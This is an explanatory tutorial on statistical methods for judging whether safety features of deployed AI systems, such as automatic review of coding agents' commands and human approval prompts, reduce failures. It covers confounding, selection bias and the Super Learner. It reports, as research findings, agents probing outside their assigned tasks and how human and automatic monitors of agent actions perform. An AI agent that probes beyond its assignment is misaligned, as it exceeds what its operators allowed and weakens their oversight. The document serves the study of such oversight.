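# Estimating how safety features relate to failure rates in deployed AI systems

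## The question, the data and a worked example

A safety feature of a deployed AI system is any component, setting or practice meant to make the system fail less often or less badly. Examples include a filter on a chatbot's output, automatic braking in a car, clinical validation of a diagnostic program before release, and a check on each command that a software agent is about to run (an agent is a program built on a language model that acts through tools such as a terminal or a browser). Developers, regulators and researchers compare the failure records of deployed systems with and without a given feature to learn whether it works.

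Operators usually don't assign safety features at random. They add them where they expect trouble, where customers demand them, or where they cost little, and each of those circumstances can also affect the failure rate. Epidemiologists have faced the same problem for decades when studying drugs and habits such as smoking, and many of the methods in use come from them and from statisticians and economists.

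### One case: who checks an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a developer's machine. In manual mode, the user approves each command that needs permission. In auto mode, a separate automatic check called a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change partly with records from real use.

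The records were sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for severity of harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database would rate a 7. Harmful actions rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

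Dividing 2.4 by 6.3 gives 0.38, but this doesn't show that automatic review prevents about three in five serious harms, because users largely chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Users who follow this advice do their dangerous work in manual mode, so that mode would have more serious harm even if the two checks were equally good.

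The percentages also depend on how many sessions the pipeline flags in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and 24 serious harms, all of them in flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests this happened, but the two percentages can't rule it out.

### Terms

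A failure is a recorded event that meets a stated definition of harm or malfunction, such as a crash, a recall or an unauthorized action. The definitions vary. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, under which an incident must lead to actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes alleged near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). That paper also lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

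Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could occur, such as miles driven or tasks run. (Epidemiologists often use the word to mean contact with the thing under study.) The failure rate is failures divided by exposure. The rate ratio is the failure rate with the feature divided by the rate without it, so a ratio below 1 means a lower failure rate with the feature. Anthropic's 0.38 has flagged sessions, not all sessions, as its denominator, so it isn't quite a rate ratio.

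A confounder is something that affects both whether a system has the feature and how often it fails. Task difficulty is a plausible confounder for the review of agents' actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single actions an agent takes through a tool) on minimal-complexity tasks, against 67% on high-complexity tasks. If complex tasks also fail more often, human review will look more effective than it is, because it falls disproportionately on easy tasks. The advice to check production changes by hand has the opposite effect. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the design determines which actions are reviewed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions in which the automatic reviewer received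 only the 720 that reached outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may act freely.

### The records

Operator logs provide the most information. They can include the user's prompts, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. They also cover uneventful runs, which are needed to measure exposure. Outsiders mostly see what the operator chooses to publish.

Some laws require companies to report incidents to an authority. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting "serious incidents", depending on the harm. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report collisions, and the state's records of autonomous miles provide the measure of exposure.

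Recall files are regulators' lists of products that manufacturers have withdrawn or corrected, with the date and the reason. They record a decision about a product, which may come long after the first malfunction, and rarely show how much people used the product.

Press-based incident databases collect cases from news coverage and public submissions. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They argue that an uncorrected count from such a source mixes how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how readily people notice and report harm. The public health researchers Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, say that incident reports yield neither rates nor valid comparisons without a defined population at risk.

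### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator runs agents on 200,000 tasks. Half are high-risk, for example because the agent can write to a live database, and half are low-risk. The operator turns on action review for some tasks, preferring high-risk ones. In action review, a second model checks each command before it runs.

| Work | Action review | Tasks | Failures | Failures per 1,000 tasks |
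|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | With | 80,000 | 160 | 2.0 |
| High-risk | Without | 20,000 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Low-risk | With | 20,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Low-risk | Without | 80,000 | 80 | 1.0 |
| All | With | 100,000 | 170 | 1.7 |
| All | Without | 100,000 | 160 | 1.6 |

In both high-risk and low-risk work, the failure rate with review is half the rate without it. The rate ratio is 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.5 for high-risk work and 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 for low-risk work. The crude comparison, which ignores risk, gives 1.7 failures per 1,000 tasks with review and 1.6 without it. That is a rate ratio of 1.06, which makes review look useless or slightly harmful.

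Each crude rate is a weighted average of the two group rates, and the weights differ:

- With review: 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7
- Without review: 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.6

Four fifths of the reviewed tasks are high-risk, compared with one fifth of the unreviewed tasks. Without review, the reviewed tasks would have failed at 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 3.4 per 1,000, assuming the unreviewed rates for their risk groups. That is 2.125 times the rate of the tasks the operator left unreviewed. Review halves the failure rate, but the riskier mix of tasks almost exactly cancels this benefit, so the crude ratio is 2.125 × 0.5 ≈ 1.06.

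The remedy is to compare failure rates with and without review for the same mix of tasks. Half of all tasks are high-risk, so high-risk and low-risk tasks get equal weight. The average is (2.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 failures per 1,000 tasks with review, and (4.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 2.5 without it. Statisticians call these standardized rates, and their ratio is 0.5.

This kind of reversal or disappearance is called Simpson's paradox, after the statistician whose 1951 figures appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*. In those figures, 50% of patients have a successful outcome whether or not they receive a medical treatment. But the success rate is higher with treatment among both men (about 61%, compared with 57% without) and women (about 44%, compared with 40%).

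The finer breakdown is not always the right one. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) argue in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that the paradox arose because people failed to see that the choice of analysis depends on the causal structure of the problem. Here the split by risk is correct because, although the table alone doesn't show it, a task's risk came before the decision to review it and influenced that decision.

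### Describing, predicting and estimating an effect

Hernán and colleagues divide the uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, meaning predicting what the world would have been like if something had been different. The invented table can be used for all three, and each use gives a different answer.

As a description, 1.06 is correct. Tasks with review did fail slightly more often.

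The raw comparison of reviewed and unreviewed tasks can also be useful for prediction. An insurer who knows whether review was on, but not how risky the work was, should expect 1.7 failures per 1,000 reviewed tasks and 1.6 per 1,000 unreviewed tasks, since review is a sign of dangerous work. An insurer who also knows the risk group can predict failures much better. Neither forecast shows what would happen if the operator switched review off. Similarly, Hernán and colleagues note that a previous hospital stay may help predict which heart failure patients will die, but this does not mean that refusing to admit them would save lives. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the general point that high predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect, and that an analysis that does identify one may not predict individual cases well.

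Jiang and Colditz followed 200 agents through 18 tasks each and logged when an agent opened files in its task folder that the task did not need. After adjustment for the underlying model, the task and how far into it the agent was, the odds that an agent would go on to probe outside its assignment were 1.96 times as high if it had opened such files earlier in the task (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). They estimate that preventing agents from opening unneeded files could avoid about a quarter of the probing, "if this association is causal". They need that condition because the agents were not assigned to open the files, so the adjustment makes a causal link more plausible but does not establish it.

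Anyone deciding whether to install, require or pay for a feature needs to know its effect. An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate, stated before choosing a method, and "the effect of review" could refer to several. If we assume that the group rates show the effect of review, reviewing all 200,000 tasks would give 250 failures and reviewing none would give 500, a difference of 1.25 per 1,000. Review prevented 1.7 failures per 1,000 among the tasks the operator reviewed, and would prevent 0.8 per 1,000 among the rest. An operator considering dropping review needs the first figure, and one considering extending it needs the second. The ratio of the failure rate with review to the rate without it is 0.5 in all three cases only because the example uses the same ratio in both groups.

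With agents, there is also a choice of which effect to estimate. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the effect of reviewing one proposed action when later actions may also be reviewed from the effect when no later action will be. It treats the gain from a standing rule, such as reviewing every order cancellation, as a separate quantity.

### Conditions for a causal reading

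The ratio of 0.5 measures the effect of review only under certain conditions. Karim (2026) lists three of these conditions in *Three routes to one answer*, a tutorial for applied researchers, and Sawarni and colleagues add a fourth.

**The feature has to be well defined.** "Review" has to mean one thing, or a few things that the analyst can tell apart. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. A log would show manual approval whether a user read each command carefully or clicked reflexively, and an average over the two cases wouldn't accurately describe either.

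**No unmeasured confounder.** Within each risk group, the reviewed and unreviewed tasks must be alike in everything else that affects failure. If, within high-risk work, the operator chose for review the tasks that touch customer payments, and these fail more often, the true ratio in that group would be below 0.5, but the table would not show this. Karim notes that the data alone cannot test this condition.

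Adjusting for more variables does not always reduce bias and can introduce it. Hernán and colleagues describe studies of smoking in pregnancy in which adjusting for birthweight made low-birthweight babies of smokers appear to have lower mortality than those of non-smokers. Smoking affects birthweight, so the adjustment introduced a bias. Grouping tasks by a risk label that staff revise after the reviewer has blocked something would be the same kind of error.

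Each risk group must include systems both with and without the safety feature, a condition known as positivity or overlap. In the example, the rate of 4.0 for high-risk work without review comes from 20,000 tasks. If the operator had reviewed all high-risk work, that rate could only have been extrapolated from a model. Karim considers this the only one of his three conditions that can be partly checked from the data, and he advises checking it before choosing an estimator.

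The **no spillover** condition requires that reviewing one task does not affect whether another fails. Agents that share a codebase could easily break this condition, since blocking a deletion in one session spares every other session that needs the file. Reviewer fatigue could also break it. In a controlled study that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, so one review seems to affect the next. Counting whole sessions instead of single commands deals with the fatigue problem. Sawarni and colleagues similarly allow effects to carry over within an agent's run and assume there are none between runs.

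### Four views and three questions

People who accept these conditions still disagree about how to estimate the link. Some would name the confounders and write down the model in advance, then keep to it whatever the failures look like. Others expect any model chosen by hand to be wrong in its details, so they let flexible algorithms learn the model from the data. They then correct the estimate for the errors this introduces, using the doubly robust methods that Karim compares.

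A third camp distrusts any adjustment and looks for a natural comparison, in which something unrelated to risk decided who got the feature. The change of default in Claude Code might provide one, though users who had already set their own default kept it. The last camp favors running an experiment. Sawarni and colleagues randomly decide whether each eligible action gets reviewed, which removes confounding by design. *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same advantage for medical AI but cautions that ethics, feasibility and cost may stand in the way.

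Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact: whether record-keepers count failures and usage in the same way with and without the feature, whether systems with the feature are comparable to those without it after the analyst adjusts for what the records contain, and what the reported uncertainty covers. In the invented example, the low-risk ratio is based on ten failures among the reviewed tasks. A standard 95% interval would reflect that small number, but it would be no wider if the operator had mislabelled half the risk groups.

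## The case for fixing the analysis in advance

Analysts who fix their analysis in advance choose the definition of failure, the confounders to adjust for and the form of the statistical model before they see how failures differ between systems with and without the feature. They usually include few variables, because deployment records often contain too few failures to support more and because they have to justify each variable from existing knowledge of the systems.

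A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the feature has no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The textbook formulas for p-values and 95% intervals assume that the analyst would have fitted the same model whatever the data looked like. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) observe in *Valid post-selection inference* that, in practice, analysts rarely keep choosing a model separate from analyzing the data.

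Data-adaptive selection means choosing variables, models or outcomes after looking at the data used to compute the estimate. It can bias the estimate, and it usually makes the reported uncertainty too small.

### Screening many features

Suppose an operator's agents have 20 optional features, none of which affects failures, and an analyst tests each one with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one useless feature looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. *Statistics in the Age of AI* calculates that with 100 tests the chance is 99.4%. The chance is different if the tests are related. For example, if the operator always switches all 20 features on together, there is only one test, and the chance is 5%.

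Readers can correct for the 20 tests, for example by requiring a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, but only if they know about all 20 and not just the one with the strongest result.

Screening also exaggerates the effects of features that do work. Suppose a feature cuts failures by a fifth, so the true rate ratio is 0.8, and equal amounts of use produce on average 36 failures with it and 45 without it. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, here −0.22. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate, is √(1/36 + 1/45) ≈ 0.22, as large as the effect itself. An estimate is significant only if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which for a beneficial feature means a ratio below about 0.65. An estimate equal to the true ratio of 0.8 would therefore not be significant. About 17% of studies this size would reach significance, and their typical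 estimate would be a ratio of about 0.57, which is a 43% reduction in failures instead of the true 20%.

The exaggeration nearly disappears when the true effect is large relative to its standard error. If the true effect were four standard errors, the significant estimates would average 4.05 standard errors. But serious failures are rare, so many comparisons of safety features will be more like the example with 36 and 45.

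### Refitting after screening

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman simulated a common procedure in which an analyst fits a model with many variables, keeps the promising ones and fits a smaller model to the same data. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) describes the design and reruns it. Each dataset has 100 rows of independent random numbers for 50 predictors and an outcome, so no predictor is truly related to the outcome. The smaller model keeps only the predictors with a p-value below 0.25 in the full model. Freedman repeated this 10 times, and Alexej repeated it 1,000 times.

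The F-test tests whether a model's predictors, taken together, explain more of the outcome than chance would. In Alexej's full models, the average F statistic was 1.05 and the average p-value was 0.50, as expected from noise. In the smaller models, the average F statistic was 3.28 and the average p-value was 0.011. An analyst who saw only a smaller model would usually conclude that its predictors were related to the outcome.

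The false signal comes from the screening. On average, 12 or 13 of the 50 useless predictors pass the 25% screen. The same number of useless predictors chosen in advance would explain about 12.5% of the variation in 100 rows. The ones that passed explained 31% on average, because the screen kept the predictors that happened to match the outcome best. The F-test compares that 31% with what predictors chosen in advance would explain, and doesn't adjust for the 37 or so that the analyst discarded.

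Discarding the weakest predictors also makes the remaining noise look smaller than it is. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, study a procedure that adds variables one at a time. They find that the underestimate starts to matter in practice when there is more than one candidate variable for every four observations. David Freedman (a different Freedman) has one for every two in his simulation, so it is a severe case. An operator with millions of logged tasks is far below the one-in-four threshold, but a regulator comparing 60 medical devices on 20 characteristics is above it.

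Variable selection can still pick many noise variables when the data contain some genuine predictors, as real data usually do. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, simulated mixtures of genuine predictors and noise variables. In most samples, a large percentage of the selected variables were noise, particularly when there were many candidates relative to the number of observations.

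### Dropping a confounder that is "not significant"

In the remaining form of selection, the analyst studies only one feature and never searches for a good result. The analyst fits a model that includes the feature and a possible confounder. If the confounder is not significant at the 5% level, the analyst drops it and reports the feature's effect from the model without it. Many people regard this as good practice.

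Suppose the outcome depends linearly on the feature and the confounder, plus normally distributed noise with known variance. The feature and the confounder have a correlation of 0.7 and are scaled to have the same spread. When both are in the model, each coefficient has standard error s. The confounder's true coefficient is 2s.

1. The analyst drops the confounder when its estimated coefficient lies between −1.96s and 1.96s. The estimate varies around 2s with standard deviation s, so this happens when a standard normal variable falls between −3.96 and −0.04. The probability is 0.484.
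2. Without the confounder in the model, the feature's coefficient includes part of the confounder's effect. The bias is 0.7 × 2s = 1.4s.
3. The shorter model has a smaller standard error, s × √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.714s, because it no longer has to separate two related variables. The bias is therefore 1.4 / 0.714 = 1.96 of the standard errors that the analyst reports.
4. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 reported standard errors on each side of the estimate. On average, its center is exactly that far from the truth, so it contains the true effect about 50% of the time.
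5. When the analyst keeps the confounder, the interval contains the true effect about 95% of the time.
6. Overall coverage is 0.484 × 0.50 + 0.516 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73.

The fourth step works because, in this model, the shorter model's estimate is statistically independent of the test on the confounder. The 50% figure therefore holds in the samples where the analyst drops the confounder.

So a 95% interval misses the true value in 27% of samples instead of 5%. The analyst gets no warning, because the shorter model's interval is 29% narrower and looks like an improvement. If the feature lowered the failure rate, with a true effect of −1.4s, and the confounder raised it, the shorter model's estimates would center on zero. The analyst would conclude that a useful feature does nothing, as in the invented action-review example, where ignoring task risk gave a rate ratio of 1.06 instead of 0.5.

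Leaving out a confounder can substantially bias the estimate even when the confounder's coefficient is not significant. Significance depends on how clearly the data distinguish that coefficient from zero, while the bias depends on the coefficient multiplied by the confounder's correlation with the feature. In this example, a coefficient too small to detect reliably is large enough to make the interval misleading.

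Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, give the general result that ignoring the selection step leads to invalid inference. They also discuss an "impossibility" result about estimating how an estimate behaves after selection, which means that analysts can't just calculate the effect of selection and correct for it. The worked example illustrates why. Coverage is about 94% if the confounder's true coefficient is 0 or 4 standard errors, 84% if it is 1 or 3, and 73% if it is 2. To know which figure applies, the analyst would need to know the true coefficient to within a fraction of a standard error, and the data can't determine it that precisely.

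More data doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A selection rule is consistent if the probability that it picks the correct model approaches 1 as the sample grows. Leeb and Pötscher call it a myth that selection by such a rule has no effect on later inference in large samples. The Bayesian information criterion, which is consistent, drops a variable in this example when its estimate is within √(ln n) standard errors of zero, where n is the number of observations. With about 8,100 observations, the cutoff is 3. The criterion then drops a confounder whose true coefficient is 3 standard errors in half of samples. The interval covers the true effect in only 16% of those samples, which brings overall coverage down to 56%. As n grows, the criterion eventually keeps any given confounder almost every time, and the bias that confounder could cause gets smaller in absolute terms. But at every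 sample size, some strength of confounder makes coverage this poor.

### Choices that nobody reports

The analyst in each of these cases followed a rule that someone could write down and study. Berk and colleagues also describe less orderly practices, such as changing a model after looking at plots of its errors, or deciding in retrospect that only one of two similar variables belongs in it, and they note that one project may combine all of these. They also describe an analyst who studies a single predictor and picks whichever control variables make its effect most significant, and they think some research may be done this way. A developer that wants to show its safety feature works has a reason to analyze the data this way, and could do so without noticing.

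The number of possible analyses grows quickly with each added choice. Twenty optional control variables give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible models, and *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox* (2010) reports fitting all of them to simulated random data. Analysts of failure records also choose what counts as a failure, and a harm score from 0 to 10 allows ten cutoffs. With four possible time windows and five optional confounders, that makes 10 × 4 × 2⁵ = 1,280 analyses of one feature.

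A person working by hand might try a dozen of these analyses, while an AI system can try them all in an afternoon and summarize only one. *Statistics in the Age of AI* argues that AI reduces the effort of producing and revising analyses faster than it reduces the effort of validating them. Its examples of hidden multiplicity include automated construction of variables, revised prompts, redefined outcomes and repeated looks at the same validation data.

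The paper gives a bound on the resulting bias, which it credits to Russo and Zou. Let Z be the data, J the analysis that someone ends up reporting, and σ a measure of the spread of each candidate's result (the result must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ). Then, under standard conditions:

|average selection bias| ≤ σ × √(2 × I(J; Z))

I(J; Z) is the mutual information between the choice of analysis and the data, or how much knowing the choice would tell someone about the data. If the analyst chose before seeing the data, the mutual information and the bias are both zero. If the analyst runs 20 independent, equally precise analyses with no real effects to find and reports the highest result, the mutual information is ln 20 ≈ 3.0 and the bound on the bias is 2.4σ. The actual bias with normally distributed results is about 1.9σ, nearly enough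 to make a typical highest result statistically significant. With 1,048,576 models to choose from, the bound can be as high as 5.3σ.

The bound makes the argument for a fixed analysis precise, but it is hard to use as a correction because nobody can calculate the mutual information for an unrecorded search. The bound also measures bias relative to what the chosen analysis would find on average in new data. If that analysis omits a confounder, the average is wrong, and the bound doesn't include this error.

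### Remedies and their costs

The remedies differ in how well they protect against a dropped confounder. This table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contain the feature's true effect in the worked example and with four times as much data, where the confounder's coefficient equals four standard errors.

| Analysis | Coverage | With four times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Always include the confounder | 95% | 95% |
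| Drop it if its p-value is above 0.05 | 73% | 94% |
| Test it on half the data, estimate the effect on the other half | 78% | 81% |
| Drop it if its p-value is above 0.05, then use a post-selection interval | 80% | 96% |
| Never include the confounder | 50% | 2.5% |

A registered plan, or preregistration, is a dated document that sets out the estimand, the definition of failure, the measure of exposure, the confounders and the model before anyone analyzes the outcomes. In the example, a plan to include the confounder whatever its p-value restores 95% coverage, but the interval is 40% wider than the shorter model's. The plan has to fix the model itself, because an analyst who registered the rule "drop the confounder if it is not significant" and followed it would still get 73% coverage.

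Plans are also hard to follow. Berk and colleagues say that a technical correction for a selection rule would, at a minimum, require the analyst to specify the rule in advance for every eventuality, follow it strictly and make no informal improvements. They doubt this is realistic outside well-conducted clinical trials. Deployment records add another difficulty because they usually exist before the plan. An operator that has watched its failure dashboard for a year can't write a plan without already knowing something about the results, and an outsider can't check how much it knew.

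Analysts can look at the predictors before they fix the analysis. Berk and colleagues point out that, when the analysis treats the predictors as fixed, choosing variables without using the outcome doesn't invalidate the inference. Analysts can therefore examine which systems have the feature, look for groups in which every system has it, and merge variables that duplicate each other, as long as they do so without looking at the failure data.

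With sample splitting, the analyst explores one part of the data freely and computes the estimate from the rest. If the two parts are independent, the choice of model has zero mutual information with the data used for the estimate, whatever the analyst did while exploring. When agents share a codebase, for example, the analyst should assign each codebase entirely to one part to keep the parts independent.

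Splitting the data loses a lot of precision when failures are rare. In the invented example of action review, low-risk work had 10 failures in 20,000 reviewed tasks and 80 failures in 80,000 unreviewed tasks, a rate ratio of 0.5 with a standard 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.96. An analyst who sets half the tasks aside has about 5 and 40 failures left. The interval widens to 0.20 to 1.27, so the analyst can no longer rule out that review does nothing. Splitting also fails to protect against a dropped confounder, because the estimate from the second half, though free of selection bias, still comes from a model without the confounder. Cross-fitting recovers much of the lost precision by using each part in turn to choose the model and to estimate the effect.

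Berk and colleagues offer confidence intervals that remain valid however the analyst chose the model, even if the choice was informal or undocumented. The method multiplies the standard error by a number larger than the usual 1.96. This number is the smallest for which the intervals for every coefficient in every model the analyst could have chosen would all be correct at once in 95% of samples. In those samples, whichever interval the analyst reports is correct.

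The size of the multiplier depends on how closely the variables are related. With 20 candidate variables and a large sample, it is about 3.0 if the variables are uncorrelated, and it can never exceed 5.6, the value from an older method by Scheffé that covers every possible combination of the variables. The intervals are between 1.5 and 2.9 times as wide as usual, and an analyst would need between 2.4 and 8 times as much data to offset the extra width. As the number of variables p grows, the multiplier grows at a rate between √(log p) and √p. Berk and colleagues provide a version with a smaller multiplier for studies of one feature with selected controls, but in some cases they construct, even this multiplier approaches a value above 63% of Scheffé's. They could compute the multiplier accurately for up to about 20 variables.

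Berk and colleagues define the target of these intervals as the feature's coefficient in whichever model the analyst selected, rather than its causal effect, and they restrict the method to describing associations. This limits the intervals' value here. If an analyst of action review dropped task risk from the model, the interval would be valid for the crude comparison, in which review looks slightly harmful. The same problem appears in the table, where the post-selection intervals cover the true effect only 80% of the time, even though their multiplier of 2.24 is slightly more than the method requires for two models.

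Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald (2015), in *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection*, measured how much an interval's coverage depends on which coefficient it is meant to capture. In one of their scenarios, the ordinary interval covered the selected model's coefficient at least 91% of the time, and the post-selection interval at least 96%. For the true coefficient in the full model, minimum coverage was only 56% for the ordinary interval and 62% for the post-selection one. In such a case, an analyst who only wants to describe the selected model can ignore selection with little harm, but the correction is not much help to one who wants to estimate the effect of a safety feature.

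The original method also assumes normally distributed errors with constant variance, which failure counts don't have. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) notes that researchers had developed it only for continuous outcomes. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) relaxes these assumptions and calibrates the intervals with a bootstrap, which approximates chance variation by repeatedly reweighting the data.

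### A fixed model can be wrong

Fixing the analysis in advance removes the bias from selection but not the bias from a bad model. This is the main objection to it, and the bottom row of the table shows an example. An analyst who registers a model without the confounder gets 50% coverage, which is worse than the 73% from testing the confounder and sometimes dropping it. With four times as much data, an analyst who tests the confounder almost always keeps it, and coverage rises to 94%. The registered model's coverage falls to 2.5%, because its interval narrows around an estimate that remains biased.

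Hansen argues in *Challenges for Econometric Model Selection* that standard methods for choosing a model wrongly assume that a true model exists. He proposes treating models as approximations, judging them by their purpose, and including uncertainty about the model in the inference. That uncertainty is a particular concern for analysts of deployed AI systems, who often have little earlier research to help them choose confounders.

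Even a complete list of confounders doesn't guarantee a good model, because the analyst also has to choose how each one enters the model. In this invented example, the feature has no effect, and each level of risk has the same number of tasks. The operator uses the feature on low-risk work, where it is cheap to run, and on high-risk work, where it seems most necessary.

| Risk level | Tasks with the feature | Failures per 1,000 tasks, with or without it |
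|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 80% | 1 |
| 2 (medium) | 20% | 1 |
| 3 (high) | 80% | 4 |

The crude failure rate is (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4) / 1.8 = 2.33 per 1,000 with the feature and (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) / 1.2 = 1.5 without it. Suppose the registered plan is to adjust for risk with a straight line, in which each step up in risk adds the same amount to the failure rate. The average risk level is exactly 2 in both groups, so this adjustment changes nothing, and the analyst reports that a feature with no effect raises the failure rate by 56%. A model with a separate rate for each risk level would correctly find no difference. The failure data would show clearly that the straight line fits badly, but an analyst who keeps strictly to the plan can't change the model.

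## The case for letting the data choose: cross-validation and ensembles

The straight-line adjustment failed because the analyst guessed wrong about how risk relates to failure, and more records would not have corrected the guess.

Analysts who favor flexible models expect most guesses about the form of the model to be wrong for deployed AI systems. Suppose an operator's agents handle ten types of task for five groups of users, under six model versions. That makes 300 combinations, or 600 counting whether the feature was on. Action review might prevent many failures in database work under an old version and none in document editing under a new one, and no theory predicts such patterns. The analyst also can't estimate a separate failure rate for every combination, because the invented action-review example has only 330 failures, about one for every two combinations. Some combinations have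 to be merged, and flexible algorithms use the data to determine which. A random forest, for example, averages many decision trees, each of which splits the records where failure rates differ most. Karim sees the appeal of not having to guess the model's form.

Defenders of this approach can also answer the case for a fixed analysis. Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2022), in *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner*, describe their method as entirely pre-specified even though it adapts to the data. The analyst lists the algorithms and the rule for choosing between them in advance. The rule favors algorithms that predict failure accurately, regardless of whether they make the safety feature look effective.

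### K-fold cross-validation

A model's accuracy on the records used to fit it is a poor guide, because a model that memorized every record would score perfectly. Cross-validation scores a model on other records. With ten folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the records at random into ten equal parts, called folds.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the model to the other nine.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the probability of failure for each record in the first fold. Compare each prediction with what happened, using a measure of error called a loss. One common loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
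4. Do the same for each of the other nine folds.
5. Average the loss over all the records.

Cross-validation predicts each record's outcome once, using a model fitted without that record. In the example with three risk levels, a straight line fitted to the failure rates predicts 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 failures per 1,000 tasks, while the true rates are 1, 1 and 4. Given enough tasks, a model with a separate rate for each level would have a lower cross-validated loss than the straight line, so the analyst would choose it.

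Any step that uses the outcomes must happen in step 2, using only the nine folds. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, cite earlier work that screened variables on the whole dataset and cross-validated only the later steps. The estimated error was close to zero even when the variables were unrelated to the outcome, for the same reason that screening made the F-test misleading in Freedman's simulation. Phillips and colleagues recommend treating each combination of screening rule and model as one candidate and rerunning the screening for every fold.

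### The Super Learner

One option is to choose the model with the lowest cross-validated loss. Another is to combine several models with the Super Learner, which *Super Learner* (van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard, 2007) introduced in its present form.

1. The analyst draws up a library of candidate algorithms, such as logistic regression, a penalized regression that shrinks weak coefficients, a random forest and a model that always predicts the average.
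2. Cross-validation gives each record one held-out prediction from each candidate.
3. A second regression predicts the actual outcomes from these held-out predictions. Its coefficients are the candidates' weights. Many analysts require the weights to be zero or more and to sum to one, so that the result is a weighted average.
4. The analyst refits every candidate to all the records and combines their predictions with the weights from step 3.

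The weights have to come from held-out predictions. Otherwise, a candidate that had memorized the data would get all the weight.

This invented example has four equally common types of task and a library of two candidates. Each candidate makes the same held-out prediction for every task of a given type, to keep the arithmetic short. All figures are failures per 1,000 tasks.

| Task type | Observed | Regression | Random forest | 0.4 × regression + 0.6 × forest |
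|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Web browsing | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Code changes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Database work | 8 | 5 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Average squared gap | | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The regression smooths away most of the extra risk in database work, and the forest overestimates it. If w is the regression's weight, the combination's average squared gap is 3w² − 3w(1 − w) + 1.5(1 − w)², which is lowest at w = 0.4. The combination is much better than either candidate because their errors mostly point in opposite directions, which makes the middle term negative. Averaging would not have helped if both had made the same errors.

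Van der Laan and colleagues tested the Super Learner on four simulated problems, each with 200 records for fitting and 5,000 for scoring. Random forests were the best single candidate on one problem and the worst on another, where they did worse than ordinary linear regression. Over all four problems, the best single candidate had 38% of linear regression's squared error, and the Super Learner had 19%. The gains on real data were smaller: the Super Learner's error was 13% below the best candidate's for predicting resistance to an HIV drug, and on a diabetes dataset it merely matched the best candidate.

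Some of the weights in these tests were negative. The paper warns against using the weights to rank the candidates, because the weights are often unstable when candidates make similar predictions. For the same reason, a large weight on a model that includes the safety feature is not evidence that the feature matters.

### The oracle result

The theory behind the method compares it with an "oracle", the candidate that someone would choose if they knew the true failure probabilities. Call a model's excess error the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the true probabilities. For a Super Learner that picks a single candidate, van der Laan and colleagues give this bound:

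expected excess error of the chosen candidate ≤ (1 + 2λ) × expected excess error of the oracle + 2C(λ) × (1 + log J) / (n × p)

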